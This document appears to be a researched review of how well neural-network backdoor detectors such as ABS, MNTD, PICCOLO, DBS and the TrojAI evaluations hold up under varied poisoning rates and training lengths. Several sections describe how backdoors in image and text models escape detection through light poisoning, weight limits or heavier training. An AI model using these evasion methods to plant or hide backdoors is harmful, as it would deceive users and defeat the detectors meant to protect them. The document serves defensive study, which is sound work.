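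They tried to build such backdoors with three adaptive attacks. In one, they trained the network to keep the activations within a layer as similar as possible, so that no neuron would stand out. ABS still detected all the resulting models, but it had to invert triggers for the top 40 neurons instead of the top ten. A user who kept the usual setting of ten would not know that she needed to check more neurons.

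### Equal attack success, unequal scores

Qiu and colleagues trained two networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, on both CIFAR10 and the German traffic signs. They poisoned 50%, 11%, 1.5% or none of the training data, which gave 16 models. The triggers were the small white square and triangle they had used against Neural Cleanse.

The attack success rate was above 99% at all three poisoning rates. At 50%, the ABS scores were as high as in the original paper. At 11%, they fell below the threshold, and at both 11% and 1.5% they were close to the clean models' scores. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because the clean models would have exceeded it too.

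A poisoning rate of 11% is higher than the 1% or 5% at which researchers more often test defenses. On CIFAR10, it means about 5,500 altered images. If the result holds generally, ABS works mainly against attackers who poison far more data than they need to.

### What the original paper reports

Liu and colleagues had also used low poisoning rates. For each of seven triggers, they trained three models, at rates of 1%, 9% and 50%, and they repeated this for seven combinations of dataset and network. For each trigger and combination, their main results give a single score for all three models. Qiu and colleagues object that this score might be the best of the three, and add that Liu and colleagues' paper does not clearly state the attack success rate (ASR).

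An appendix lists the attack success rates. For patch triggers on CIFAR10 and the traffic signs, the average over the three models was at least 99.5%, so the lightly poisoned models had working backdoors. Liu and colleagues also plot each model's score and describe the clean and backdoored models as clearly separated. Of the 161 backdoored models they trained on these two datasets, 98 had a poisoning rate of 1% or 9%. If those 98 had scored like clean models, the two groups would have overlapped heavily. The original evidence therefore contradicts the later finding, even though it doesn't include a separate score for each poisoning rate.

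The paper is less clear about which models ABS classifies as backdoored. Its stated rule is an outlier test, not the 0.88 threshold. The test compares a suspected neuron's score with those of 100 random neurons in the same model. Liu and colleagues do not report how many models this rule flags. The "detection rate" they compare with Neural Cleanse's is an average of scores, not the share of models detected.

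In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (2024), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested ABS at poisoning rates of 1%, 10% and 50% with the 0.88 threshold. Patch triggers and triggers blended into the whole image scored 1.00 at every rate. A trigger that slightly warps the image scored between 0.96 and 0.99, scoring highest at the lowest rate. They conclude that the poisoning rate has minimal impact. Three of them had helped develop ABS, so they had a stake in the result but also experience running the method.

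### What running the released code can show

The experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows what happens when someone downloads ABS and uses its default threshold on a backdoored model. A simple installation error is unlikely, since the same code and networks gave high scores in their successful test at 50%. As in their Neural Cleanse experiment, however, they trained only one model for each setting.

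Such a test also cannot show that the method itself must fail, because a failure could come from the code or its settings. In the notes accompanying the code, Liu, the ABS paper's first author, warns that one released version works only on CIFAR10 and may not support some network structures. Anyone who wants to scan traffic-sign models with it has to adapt it first. Liu also writes that using 50 clean images instead of ten can make the results more stable, and that the version for the TrojAI competition has an improved trigger search.

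Whether the training set keeps clean copies of the stamped images may also matter. Liu and colleagues explain that a poisoned training set usually contains two versions of the same image, a clean one with its true label and a stamped one with the target label. The trigger is the only difference between them, which helps the network learn it as a strong feature. Their poisoning rate of 9% fits this, since adding one stamped copy for every ten originals means that one image in eleven is stamped. Qiu and colleagues describe stamping randomly selected images and changing their labels, which suggests that they kept no clean copies. Neither paper tests whether keeping clean copies affects the score.

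Training details can move a score across the threshold. Zhang and colleagues ran the original form of the warping attack on CIFAR10. That form includes special training to make the network respond only to the exact warp, and ABS gave the network a score of 0.50. The scores above 0.95 came from models trained without that step.

The two sets of results don't settle how the poisoning rate affects detection, since ABS can miss a working backdoor at a rate of 11% and detect one at 1%.

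### Does light poisoning spread the backdoor?

Qiu and colleagues suggest that "one possible reason" for the low scores is that heavy poisoning changes a few neurons drastically, while lighter poisoning spreads the backdoor over many neurons that have to work together. They inferred this from the scores and did not measure how many neurons carried the backdoor. Stimulating groups of neurons, or inverting triggers for 40 candidates as in the adaptive tests, would have tested this more directly.

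The best measurements come from another defense, *BAN* (2024). It tries to separate a network's benign features from those that may belong to a backdoor, and calculates a loss for each set. The features are easier to separate when the two losses are further apart. The models were trained on CIFAR10 with a simple patch trigger.

| Poisoning rate | ASR | Loss, benign features | Loss, possible backdoor features |
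|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.69% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 5% | 99.41% | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 100.00% | 0.35 | 2.06 |
| 50% | 99.97% | 0.84 | 4.27 |

The ASR hardly changes, but the gap between the losses grows sharply between 5% and 10%. Backdoors planted with less poisoned data are evidently harder to separate from the network's normal features. This supports only part of the explanation, because a backdoor can be mixed with normal features without being spread over many neurons.

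Attempts to delete the responsible neurons give less direct evidence. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023) reports that a method called ANP reduced clean accuracy to 14.42% at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, or 25 CIFAR10 images. The paper conjectures that backdoor neurons are better hidden among the benign ones at low rates. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, reports that for one attack ANP deleted 328 neurons at a rate of 5% and 466 at 10%. It takes this as a sign that heavier poisoning makes the backdoor neurons easier to identify. The lower count at 5% doesn't rule out that lighter poisoning spreads the backdoor across more neurons, because ANP may have missed some of them.

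In language models, the assumption seems to depend on what the backdoor does. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested whether removing parts of a model destroys a backdoor before it destroys general ability, as it should if the backdoor sits in a small circuit. When whole attention heads or layers were removed, backdoors that stop a model from refusing requests did fail before general ability. In the other cases tested, the backdoor was at least as widely distributed as general ability.

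### Staying close to a clean model

In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues tried to spread the backdoor on purpose. They trained a clean model and then continued training on poisoned data, without letting any weight move more than 0.01 from its clean value. If a training step took a weight $\theta_i$ too far, they moved it back to the limit:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\big(\max(\theta_i,\ \theta_i^{\text{clean}}-0.01),\ \theta_i^{\text{clean}}+0.01\big)$$

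They poisoned half the data, a rate at which ABS had worked before.

| Dataset | Network | ASR | Score, clean model | Score, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ResNet18 | 99.84% | 0.2124 | 0.2176 |
| CIFAR10 | VGG16 | 99.82% | 0.5767 | 0.5603 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet18 | 99.78% | 0.0856 | 0.0958 |
| Traffic signs | VGG16 | 99.91% | 0.3268 | 0.3116 |

All four backdoored models pass, and both VGG16 models score slightly lower than their clean counterparts. The clean scores also range from 0.09 to 0.58, so even a threshold that suits one combination would be of little use for another.

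Qiu and colleagues explain that the limit forces many neurons to share the backdoor. This is plausible, but the limit applies to each weight separately, so many small changes can still add up within one neuron. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs with an activation of 1, raising each weight by 0.01 raises its total input by 10. They also don't report results for a model trained in the same two stages without the limit, so the two-stage training may have contributed to the low scores.

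An attacker has to impose such a limit deliberately, so it is debatable whether this failure is non-adaptive. The journal version, *Toward a Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, includes the poisoning rate among its five factors but not the weight limit.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test, but they penalized distance from a clean model instead of setting a fixed limit on it. ABS detected the patch triggers, a type it had missed in the earlier experiment, but missed all the blended and warped triggers.

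A high ASR therefore doesn't make a backdoor easy to detect. Under the strongest penalty that Zhang and colleagues applied, the patch backdoor had an ASR of 100% and an ABS score of 1.00, while the blended backdoor had an ASR of 99.93% and an ABS score of 0.36. The ASR depends only on the network's output, but ABS relies on a particular kind of trace inside the network, which the attacker can partly control. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) describes a similar trade-off in the choice of poisoning rate, where poisoning more data makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect.

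## MNTD: a meta-classifier that responds to how long a model was trained

ABS looks for a predefined trace, a single neuron that can force a label. MNTD learns what to look for. Xu and colleagues train thousands of small models, half of them with backdoors, and then train a classifier to tell the two halves apart. The method works with two classes and doesn't need a small trigger. But the classifier can also pick up differences unrelated to backdoors. Qiu and colleagues found that training a clean model for longer raises its score.

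### Learning from shadow models

The defender starts with a small clean dataset for the same task as the target, the model she wants to inspect. For CIFAR10, Xu and colleagues used 2% of the training set, or 1,000 images. She uses this data to train what are called shadow models, 2,048 clean ones from different random starting points and 2,048 backdoored ones. They can be much less accurate than the target, since they only have to show how a backdoor changes a model's answers.

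Each backdoored shadow model gets its own random attack. The defender stamps an image $x$ with the usual formula, extended by a transparency $\alpha$:

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha x\big)$$

Here $m$ is again the mask and $t$ holds the trigger's colors. At $\alpha = 0$ the trigger replaces the pixels, and at $\alpha$ near 1 it is a faint overlay. She also draws the target label at random and adds stamped copies numbering 5% to 50% of the clean dataset.

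The meta-classifier is a neural network with two layers. It never sees a model's weights, only the model's answers to ten queries, which are artificial inputs $x_1, \dots, x_{10}$. With ten classes, each answer consists of ten numbers, so the answers of a model $f$ form a list $R(f)$ of 100 numbers. The meta-classifier turns this list into one score. Training adjusts the queries and the meta-classifier's weights $\theta$ together to minimize

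$$\sum_i L\big(\text{META}(R(f_i);\theta),\ b_i\big)$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if shadow model $f_i$ has a backdoor and 0 if not, and $L$ is the classification error. The queries begin as random noise and gradually become inputs on which clean and backdoored shadow models answer differently. To inspect the target, the defender submits the ten finished queries and reads off the score.

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on 256 clean and 256 backdoored models for each type of attack. On CIFAR10, the AUC was 91.95% for patch triggers and 95.45% for triggers blended into the whole image. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, both figures exceeded 99%. MNTD also detected kinds of backdoors that were not in the shadow models, including some that the attacker planted by altering a finished model. An attacker who knew the whole system could evade the basic version, but a version with randomly chosen parts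 kept an AUC of around 90%.

### A threshold that does not carry over

Qiu and colleagues needed a detection threshold to judge a single model. The released code uses the median score of the test models. This suits the experiment because exactly half of the test models have backdoors. If only one of eight models had a backdoor, the median threshold would still flag four, at least three of them wrongly. A user with only one model could not use this threshold, because the median would be that model's own score.

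Qiu and colleagues therefore set the threshold at the median score of the shadow models used to train the meta-classifier, which any defender can calculate. The code trains five meta-classifiers for each dataset. For the first one on MNIST, the threshold was −4.69, while the median score of the test models with patch triggers and their clean counterparts was 15.70, and the detector judged 50.00% of these test models correctly. Across all ten meta-classifiers, the thresholds ranged from −4.69 to 0.03, the test medians ranged from 1.60 to 17.39, and the accuracy never exceeded 52.54%.

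The AUC stayed high because it depends only on the order of the test models' scores. The scores can all lie above the training threshold and still be ranked almost perfectly. A threshold near the test median would work, but to find it the user needs other test models that she already knows to be clean or backdoored.

The errors must have been mostly false alarms, in which a user would reject a clean model, since the test medians lay above the thresholds and the backdoored models generally scored higher than the clean ones. If the target models scored lower than the shadow models, the user would instead accept backdoored models.

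*UMD* chose MNTD's threshold using the correct answers, which no user has, and allowed 5% false alarms overall. MNTD then caught 45% of the source-agnostic backdoors on CIFAR10, 25% on traffic signs and 55% on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. K-Arm, a detector that uses trigger inversion, caught between 90% and 100% with a threshold chosen the same way, so these backdoors were not unusually hard to find. Each percentage is based on only 20 backdoored models, and *UMD* presents a competing defense. Still, the results suggest that a better threshold alone would not have been enough.

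### Four more passes through the data

Qiu and colleagues next examined the AUC itself by keeping the meta-classifier fixed and changing how long the CIFAR10 test models were trained. In the released code, these models train for four epochs, or passes through the data. When the clean models trained for eight epochs and the backdoored ones for four, the AUC for patch triggers fell from 96% to about 50%. Training the backdoored models for one epoch instead of four also lowered the AUC, to about 65% for blended triggers.

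They also varied the batch size (the number of images a network processes before each update of its weights) and the share of the dataset used for training. The AUC fell when the clean models had smaller batches or more data, and when the backdoored models had larger batches or less data. All these changes affect the number of updates. A clean model trained for eight epochs receives 2,000 updates instead of 1,000. In each experiment, the scores of the group with more training rose relative to those of the other group.

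Changing the training length of only one group is a fair test because a user might well download a clean model trained for eight epochs or a backdoored one trained for four. If the two get similar scores, she cannot use the score to tell which kind she has. The failure also doesn't depend on a clever attacker, since the backdoored models in the eight-epoch test were the same as before.

Models trained for only a few epochs are unusual in practice, so Qiu and colleagues also trained 40 models to convergence, the point at which further training brings little improvement. They used VGG11, a standard image-recognition network, and the full CIFAR10 training set. Half the models had backdoors, with an average ASR of 99.99%. MNTD's AUC was 43.2% when they trained all the models for 50 epochs, and fell to 13.3% when they trained the clean ones for 100 epochs instead.

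An AUC of 13.3% means that when a random clean model is paired with a random backdoored one, the clean model scores higher in about 87 of 100 pairs. Reversing the verdicts would raise the AUC to 86.7%, but the reversed detector would fail on the original test models, where the backdoored ones score higher. The correct direction depends on which models trained longer, and the user doesn't know that.

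Of the two VGG11 results, the second is stronger evidence. With 20 models of each kind, chance alone typically moves the AUC by about nine percentage points, so the first result, 43.2%, is hardly distinguishable from guessing. The unfamiliar architecture may also have contributed, since the meta-classifier had trained only on a smaller, seven-layer network. The further fall to 13.3% is too large for chance and involved no change of architecture. The extra training raised the clean models' accuracy only from 80.02% to 80.65%, so a user would barely have noticed it.

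*Model X-ray* (2024), which proposes a rival detector, also found that MNTD did poorly on ordinary models. It tested MNTD with 2,048 shadow models on four combinations of dataset and network. The average AUC over seven attacks was between 52.7% and 60.3%, and for patch triggers on CIFAR10 it was 52.5%. *Model X-ray* attributes this to poor transfer from the attacks on the shadow models to the real ones, but its experiment does not separate the effects of attack, architecture and training length. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) gives much higher figures for MNTD on CIFAR10, 92% and 95.5%. These almost exactly match Xu and colleagues' results, so they are probably quoted from there.

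### What the score measures

The four groups of CIFAR10 models in these experiments differ greatly in how thoroughly they were trained. The update counts below are for clean models trained with a batch size of 100. The first two rows give the range of medians over five meta-classifiers.

| Models | Share of training set | Epochs | Updates | Clean accuracy | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
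| Shadow models for training MNTD | 2% | 100 | 1,000 | 39% | −3.26 to 0.03 |
| Original test models | 50% | 4 | 1,000 | 61% | 2.98 to 8.57 |
| VGG11, clean | 100% | 50 | 25,000 | 80% | 46.83 |
| VGG11, clean, trained longer | 100% | 100 | 50,000 | 81% | 82.86 |

The backdoored VGG11 models, trained for 50 epochs, had a median score of 45.18, slightly below the clean VGG11 models' median. Even the clean models scored far above every threshold from the shadow models.

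No single column explains the scores. The first two groups received the same number of updates, but the test models were trained on 25 times as many images and became more accurate. The last two groups have almost the same accuracy, yet the score nearly doubled with the number of epochs, which suggests that it keeps rising after accuracy has nearly stopped improving. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the meta-classifier gives higher scores to models closer to convergence.

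The first two rows also reveal a confound in the original setup. Xu and colleagues gave the attacker half of the training set and the defender 2%, which is realistic for a defender with little data but meant that the shadow models and test models were trained differently. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this difference moved the threshold. The AUC stayed high because it measured how well the score separates clean from backdoored test models, which were all trained the same way. A user may have to judge a model without knowing how it was trained.

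Qiu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor raises such a score because it is the one task that every backdoored model learns completely. The original CIFAR10 test models with patch triggers classified only 61% of clean images correctly, but their ASR was 99.7%. Among half-trained models, only those with a backdoor have learned a task thoroughly. This difference would disappear once the clean models had thoroughly learned their own task.

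Another difference comes from how Xu and colleagues poison the data. They add stamped copies to the clean images without replacing any, so a backdoored model trains on 5% to 50% more examples per epoch. Over four epochs, it receives between 1,050 and 1,500 updates, compared with 1,000 for a clean model. The meta-classifier could have learned to recognize this extra training. Neither paper measures how much of the original AUC comes from it.

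Something connected with the backdoor also raised the score, but not enough to outweigh four more epochs of training. The clean models trained for eight epochs received 2,000 updates, more than any backdoored model trained for four. If the score depended only on the number of updates, these clean models would have outscored nearly all the backdoored ones, and the AUC would have been close to zero instead of 50%.

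In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017) had already shown that a network's answers reveal details of how it was trained. From the answers of digit classifiers to 100 queries, they identified the size of the training set in 84.8% of cases, the optimization algorithm in 79.3% and the batch size in 54.3%. Guessing would have been right in 33.3% of cases for each. Xu and colleagues note that they adapted their method of tuning queries from this work. A meta-classifier that learns from such answers will use information about training whenever it helps to separate the shadow models.

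### Shadow models that resemble the target

A defender of MNTD could reply that a meta-classifier, like any classifier, should be trained on examples similar to those it will classify. Oh et al. advise covering all the expected properties of the target, though they found that missing a few was not too damaging. When their shadow models did not cover the target's optimization algorithm or batch size, their method kept 70% of its advantage over guessing in predicting the remaining properties.

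Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on unfamiliar architectures by training a meta-classifier on five kinds of network that distinguish dogs from cats, then testing it on a sixth. With each of the six held out in turn, the AUCs were between 81% and 90%. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, repeats their finding that MNTD appears to work on unfamiliar architectures. But the random attack settings Xu and colleagues used vary the trigger, the target label and the amount of poisoned data, not the length of training.

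One remedy is to train the shadow models with the target's recipe, but the defender would have to know that recipe, and 1,000 images may not be enough to train models as accurate as the target. Training would also take longer. In the MNIST experiment, 4,096 shadow models took about 12 seconds each, or 14 hours in total. Qiu and colleagues note that training a full ResNet50, a much larger network, takes about one hour. A defender with the skill and computing power to run MNTD might as well train the model she needs herself.

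Xu and colleagues note that the shadow models are needed only once per task, after which checking a model takes 2.6 milliseconds, and that 256 shadow models already give good results. The original 14 hours is therefore a short time for a marketplace that checks hundreds of models for the same task. But if each shadow model needs an hour of training to match a well-trained target, even 256 of them take almost 11 days, and the marketplace would need a new set for every training recipe that differs too much from the one used for the shadow models.

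A less demanding remedy is to vary the length of training among the shadow models, using the same distribution of lengths for clean and backdoored models. The meta-classifier could then not use training length to tell the two apart. Qiu and colleagues did not try this, so their results do not show how well MNTD would work without the confound.

A detector trained on networks similar to those it is tested on can work extremely well. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition whose organizers included some of MNTD's developers. Participants received labeled networks from the same datasets and types of attack as the test networks. The winning detector reached an AUC of 99.98%, while MNTD, a baseline, reached 63.4%. MNTD's low score does not count as a non-adaptive failure, because the organizers deliberately kept the backdoored networks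 similar to clean ones to make them harder to detect.

Either remedy would narrow the original claim, which is that a defender with query access and a small clean dataset can inspect a model for her task, whatever the attacker's strategy. The claim would then apply only when the target's training resembles that of the shadow models. The same condition matters for meta-classifiers that inspect text models and for detectors built for competitions. A company that trains its own models can check this condition against its records, but someone who downloads a model without a training record cannot.

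## Text-classifier detectors under lighter and heavier training

Training length also affects detectors for text classifiers. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested three detectors on backdoors planted with lighter or heavier training than benchmarks normally use. In most comparisons, both changes made the backdoors harder to detect. One detector also missed nearly every backdoor on one dataset with ordinary training.

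### Inverting a trigger made of words

Trigger inversion can change an image's pixels gradually, but it can't move gradually from the word "good" to the word "terrible". A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a search can adjust those numbers gradually, but the result usually matches no real word. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the attacker's trigger was "immensity". The search found an embedding that changed the label of all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", had an ASR of only 25%.

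PICCOLO is one of the two inversion methods that Yan and colleagues tested. The other is DBS, which Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, describe. Both come from the Purdue University group behind ABS, and both search over mixtures of real words or tokens. DBS gives every token $j$ in the vocabulary a share $\alpha_j$ of each position in the trigger:

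$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(w_j/\lambda)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k/\lambda)}$$

The shares add up to 1, and the embedding at that position is the weighted average of all token embeddings. The search adjusts the numbers $w_j$ to minimize the average loss

$$\mathcal L(t,y) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[-\log p_y(x\oplus t)\big]$$

where $x \oplus t$ is a clean text with the candidate trigger $t$ inserted, and $p_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the label $y$.

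The temperature $\lambda$ controls how much the result mixes tokens. At a high temperature the loss changes smoothly, but the search ends with a blend of many tokens. At a low temperature one token gets nearly all the weight, but the search easily gets stuck on tokens that don't work. DBS therefore starts high and lowers the temperature whenever the loss is small. If the loss stays large, it raises the temperature again and adds random noise. DBS flags the model if the lowest loss it finds is below a threshold. The method assumes that the true trigger has a very small loss.

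PICCOLO mixes whole words from a list of 7,000, so the three tokens that make up "immensity" stay together. It then tries the most likely words alone and in pairs, and flags the model if any word or pair has an ASR above 90%. This test can miss a long trigger, because one or two of its words may not be enough to activate the backdoor. PICCOLO therefore also measures how strongly the classifier relies on the parts of its internal signal that reveal a suspected word's presence, and flags the model if this score exceeds 170. A model with a seven-word trigger scored 193, and a clean one scored 119.

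The third detector is a meta-classifier based on the winning entry in the Trojan Detection Challenge. It uses the minimum, maximum, median, average and standard deviation of each layer's weights, whereas MNTD uses the model's outputs. Yan and colleagues trained it on 100 models, half of them with backdoors, using training settings typical of the TrojAI benchmark.

### Good scores on the benchmark

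They first ran all three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from round 9 of TrojAI, half of them backdoored.

| Detector | Clean models judged correctly | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Meta-classifier | 100% | 69% |

Even here, DBS and the meta-classifier each missed about 22 of the 70 backdoors. The benchmark also covers a limited range. The sentiment models learned from IMDB movie reviews, and the triggers were words or phrases, according to *nlp-summary-jan2022*, a description of the round by NIST, the U.S. standards institute. Backdoored models had to score above 0.9 on triggered text, so the round contained no weak backdoors. Yan and colleagues report that TrojAI uses poisoning rates from 1% to 10% and learning rates, which set the size of each weight update, from 0.00001 to 0.00004.

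They argue that such values suit someone who wants a strong backdoor after little training. An attacker needs to train the model only once, and may accept a backdoor that works most of the time.

### Three training intensities

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language model, on two classification tasks. SST-2 contains sentences from movie reviews, labeled positive or negative, and HSOL contains forum posts, labeled as hate speech or not. The trigger was a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They varied training intensity, their term for how thoroughly the model learns the poisoned examples.

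| Intensity | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | Training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light ("conservative") | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the ASR reaches 70% |
| Default ("moderate") | 3% | 0.00001 | When the ASR reaches 70% |
| Heavy ("aggressive") | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 epochs |

Clean accuracy was between 91% and 95% throughout. The average ASR was 74% to 91% after light training and 75% to 98% after default training. After heavy training it was 100%, except for the sentence-structure trigger on SST-2, which stayed at 75%.

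Yan and colleagues present the light and heavy training settings as choices an attacker might make to evade detection, but users can also arrive at these settings on their own. Someone who adds poisoned texts to a public dataset doesn't control how long its users train their models.

Light and heavy training each made detection harder than default training did in 12 of 18 comparisons, which covered two datasets, three triggers and three detectors. That count alone is modest evidence, because if a change of intensity were as likely to help a detector as to hurt it, 12 or more of 18 independent comparisons would come out worse about 12% of the time. The largest drop is more convincing. In one HSOL setting, the meta-classifier went from detecting every backdoored model to detecting none. Heavy training did more harm than light training to every detector except PICCOLO, for which the reverse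 was true.

### PICCOLO on SST-2

The most worrying result for an ordinary user is that PICCOLO detected almost none of the backdoored SST-2 models that had received default training. The benchmark results did not reveal this failure, although the benchmark's models also classified movie reviews. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) still reports an AUC of around 0.9 for PICCOLO on a collection of 3,839 models. An average over such a collection can stay high even when the detector fails completely on one kind of model.

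These backdoors are within the threat model that Liu and colleagues claim for PICCOLO, which covers triggers made of words, sentences and sentence structures and has no minimum ASR. They had also tested PICCOLO on SST-2, using classifiers built from BERT, another pretrained language model. It detected 18 of 20 backdoors with a sentence-structure trigger and raised one false alarm on 20 clean models.

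The two groups probably used very different amounts of poisoned data. Liu and colleagues counted twelve phrases typical of the trigger structure, such as "when you", in an SST-2 training set of 6,921 sentences. The phrases appeared 62 times in the clean data and 889 times in the poisoned data. At a poisoning rate of 3%, about 208 sentences would carry the trigger, far too few to account for the increase.

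PICCOLO's first test is also likely to miss weak backdoors. It requires an ASR above 90% on 20 sentences, so at least 19 must change label. After default training, the word trigger had an average ASR of 78% on SST-2, and a trigger with that success rate would pass only about 5% of the time. On HSOL, where the ASR was 91%, it would pass about 45% of the time. So even if PICCOLO recovered the exact trigger word on SST-2, it would usually have to rely on its second test, whose threshold Liu and colleagues set empirically.

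However, a weak trigger cannot fully explain this. When Liu and colleagues attacked PICCOLO's search directly, PICCOLO still caught at least 80% of the models whose attack success rate (ASR) was above 70%. Yan and colleagues do not say whether PICCOLO failed to find the right words on SST-2 or found them and scored them too low.

### Why both kinds of training hide the trigger

To explain the failures, Yan and colleagues measured the loss at and around the true trigger for one of the sentence backdoors. The loss at the trigger was about 0.6 after default training and about 5.0 after light training. The surrounding slopes still led toward the trigger, so the search could find it, but a detector that flags only candidates with a very small loss would not flag it as a trigger.

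The 5.0 seems unlikely to be an average loss per text. Light training stopped only once the ASR reached 70%, and with two classes, every successful text has a loss below 0.69. For the average to reach 5.0, the remaining 30% would need an average loss of at least 15, which corresponds to a probability of about one in three million for the target label. The published value may be a sum over several texts, or the trigger may have been placed differently in the measurement than in the attack.

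The explanation also holds for a smaller number. An attack on a two-class model succeeds when the target label's probability exceeds 50%. Shen and colleagues obtained their best results on SST-2 with a loss threshold of 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of 74%. If a model gave the target label a probability of 60% on every triggered text, the ASR would be 100%, but the loss would be 0.51, which is above the threshold, so DBS would classify the model as clean.

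Shen and colleagues had considered attacks of this kind. They changed the training so that it stopped reducing the loss on triggered texts once the loss reached a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.5, DBS still judged 80% to 85% of models correctly, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 79% to 85%. With a limit of 1, DBS's accuracy fell to between 55% and 65%, but the ASR also fell, to about half or less. They concluded that an attacker can hardly combine a high ASR with a loss large enough to escape detection.

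This argument does not apply to heavy training, because heavy training leaves the loss at the trigger low. The model learns the trigger so exactly that similar inputs no longer activate the backdoor. The loss is then almost flat except very close to the trigger, where it drops sharply, so a gradient-based search has almost no slope to follow until it is nearly at the trigger. Trying every possibility works for a single word, but ten words from PICCOLO's list of 7,000 can form about $2.8\times10^{38}$ sequences.

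DBS showed a milder form of this weakness in its original tests, against an attack called SOS. SOS adds fragments of the trigger phrase to the training data with correct labels, so that only the complete phrase activates the backdoor. Shen and colleagues explain that this shrinks the region from which their search can reach the trigger. DBS still classified 87.5% of the models correctly, but only after they raised the threshold from 0.3 to 1. Heavy training seems to have a similar effect without specially prepared data.

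The meta-classifier doesn't search for a trigger, so it fails for a different reason. Heavy training moves the weights much further from their starting values, and the resulting statistics no longer resemble those of the 100 models the meta-classifier learned from. MNTD had the same problem with models trained longer than its shadow models.

### How far the results reach

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only classification, using one pretrained model, two datasets and three kinds of trigger. In the conference version (2025), they kept their conclusion but limited it to methods based on trigger inversion or meta-classifiers.

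The controlled experiment also reports only the share of backdoored models that each detector caught, not the false alarms on clean models for the same task. A detector that flagged every model would score 100% at every training intensity, so the high scores do not prove that a detector works on these tasks, though the misses are solid evidence of failure. The experiment also does not show how the meta-classifier would classify a clean model after 200 epochs.

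Yan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using models backdoored at different training intensities to train meta-classifiers and to set the decision rules of inversion methods. A meta-classifier such as MNTD would also need clean models that vary in the same way. For DBS, a higher threshold could catch lightly trained backdoors but also cause more false alarms. It would not help with heavily trained backdoors if the search never reaches the trigger.

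Some later work varies at least one part of the training intensity. *ConfGuard* (2025) proposes detecting triggered inputs to text-generating models by looking for unusually high confidence in the output. On one question-answering task, the method detected few triggered inputs at low poisoning rates and nearly all of them at 15%. The paper suggests that with a fixed number of epochs, a few poisoned examples don't produce the high confidence the detector relies on.

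*PoTS* (2025) has an auditor check the steps of training rather than only the finished model. This requires a training record. The paper reports that the method catches poisoning even at very low poisoning rates for most of the models tested. *BackFlush* (2026), which proposes a competing method, argues that PoTS misses backdoors added after the initial training.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) has the closest test of training length. It compares methods for spotting triggered inputs after a language model has trained on 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 samples. With a simple trigger, all methods worked well by 4,096 samples, with AUCs above 0.94. With a trigger that depended on context, two older methods stayed close to guessing despite the additional training, while the paper's own method was nearly perfect. These tests cover the early stages of learning a backdoor,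 whereas 200 epochs on an SST-2 training set of 6,921 sentences would amount to almost 1.4 million samples.

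## TrojAI: detectors tested on models their makers had not seen

The benchmark on which PICCOLO did well comes from TrojAI, a program of IARPA, the research agency of the U.S. intelligence services. Its evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and tested detectors on models that the detectors' developers could not see. They also found that several detectors did well on new models of a familiar kind but often did poorly on models from the next round of the competition.

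### Competition rounds and hidden models

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of competition rounds, each devoted to one kind of model. The early rounds covered image classifiers, and later ones covered text models, object detectors, malware detectors, agents that act in simulated worlds and large language models.

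The evaluators divided each round's models into three sets. They published the training set for teams to develop detectors on, kept the test set on servers at NIST, and held back a holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. Each team could submit its detector as a self-contained program at most about twice a day, and NIST ran it without an internet connection. NIST's *Trojan Detection Evaluation* notes that the results appeared on a public leaderboard. Because the test models were hidden, researchers could not help a detector by inspecting difficult models themselves. After each round, according to IARPA, the evaluators analyzed the conditions under which the detectors worked.

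At first the leaderboard ranked detectors by cross-entropy. A detector gives each model a probability $p$ of having a backdoor, and its loss on that model is

$$\ell = \begin{cases}-\log p & \text{if the model has a backdoor}\\ -\log(1-p) & \text{if it is clean}\end{cases}$$

The cross-entropy is the average loss, so lower is better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half that.

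This rule penalizes overconfident mistakes heavily. Giving a clean model a 0.999 probability of being backdoored results in a cross-entropy of 6.9 for that model, compared with 2.3 for a probability of 0.9, although a user would reject the model either way. Teams therefore put much of their effort into adjusting the probabilities. In a round on classifiers of malicious PDF files, one team allowed its detector only two answers, 0 and 0.92. This gave the lowest cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, and an AUC of 95.8%. A detector that caught all 60 backdoored models and falsely flagged five of the 60 clean ones would get both figures. Another submission by the same team used the full range of probabilities and had a worse cross-entropy, 0.244, but the best AUC of the round, 99.2%.

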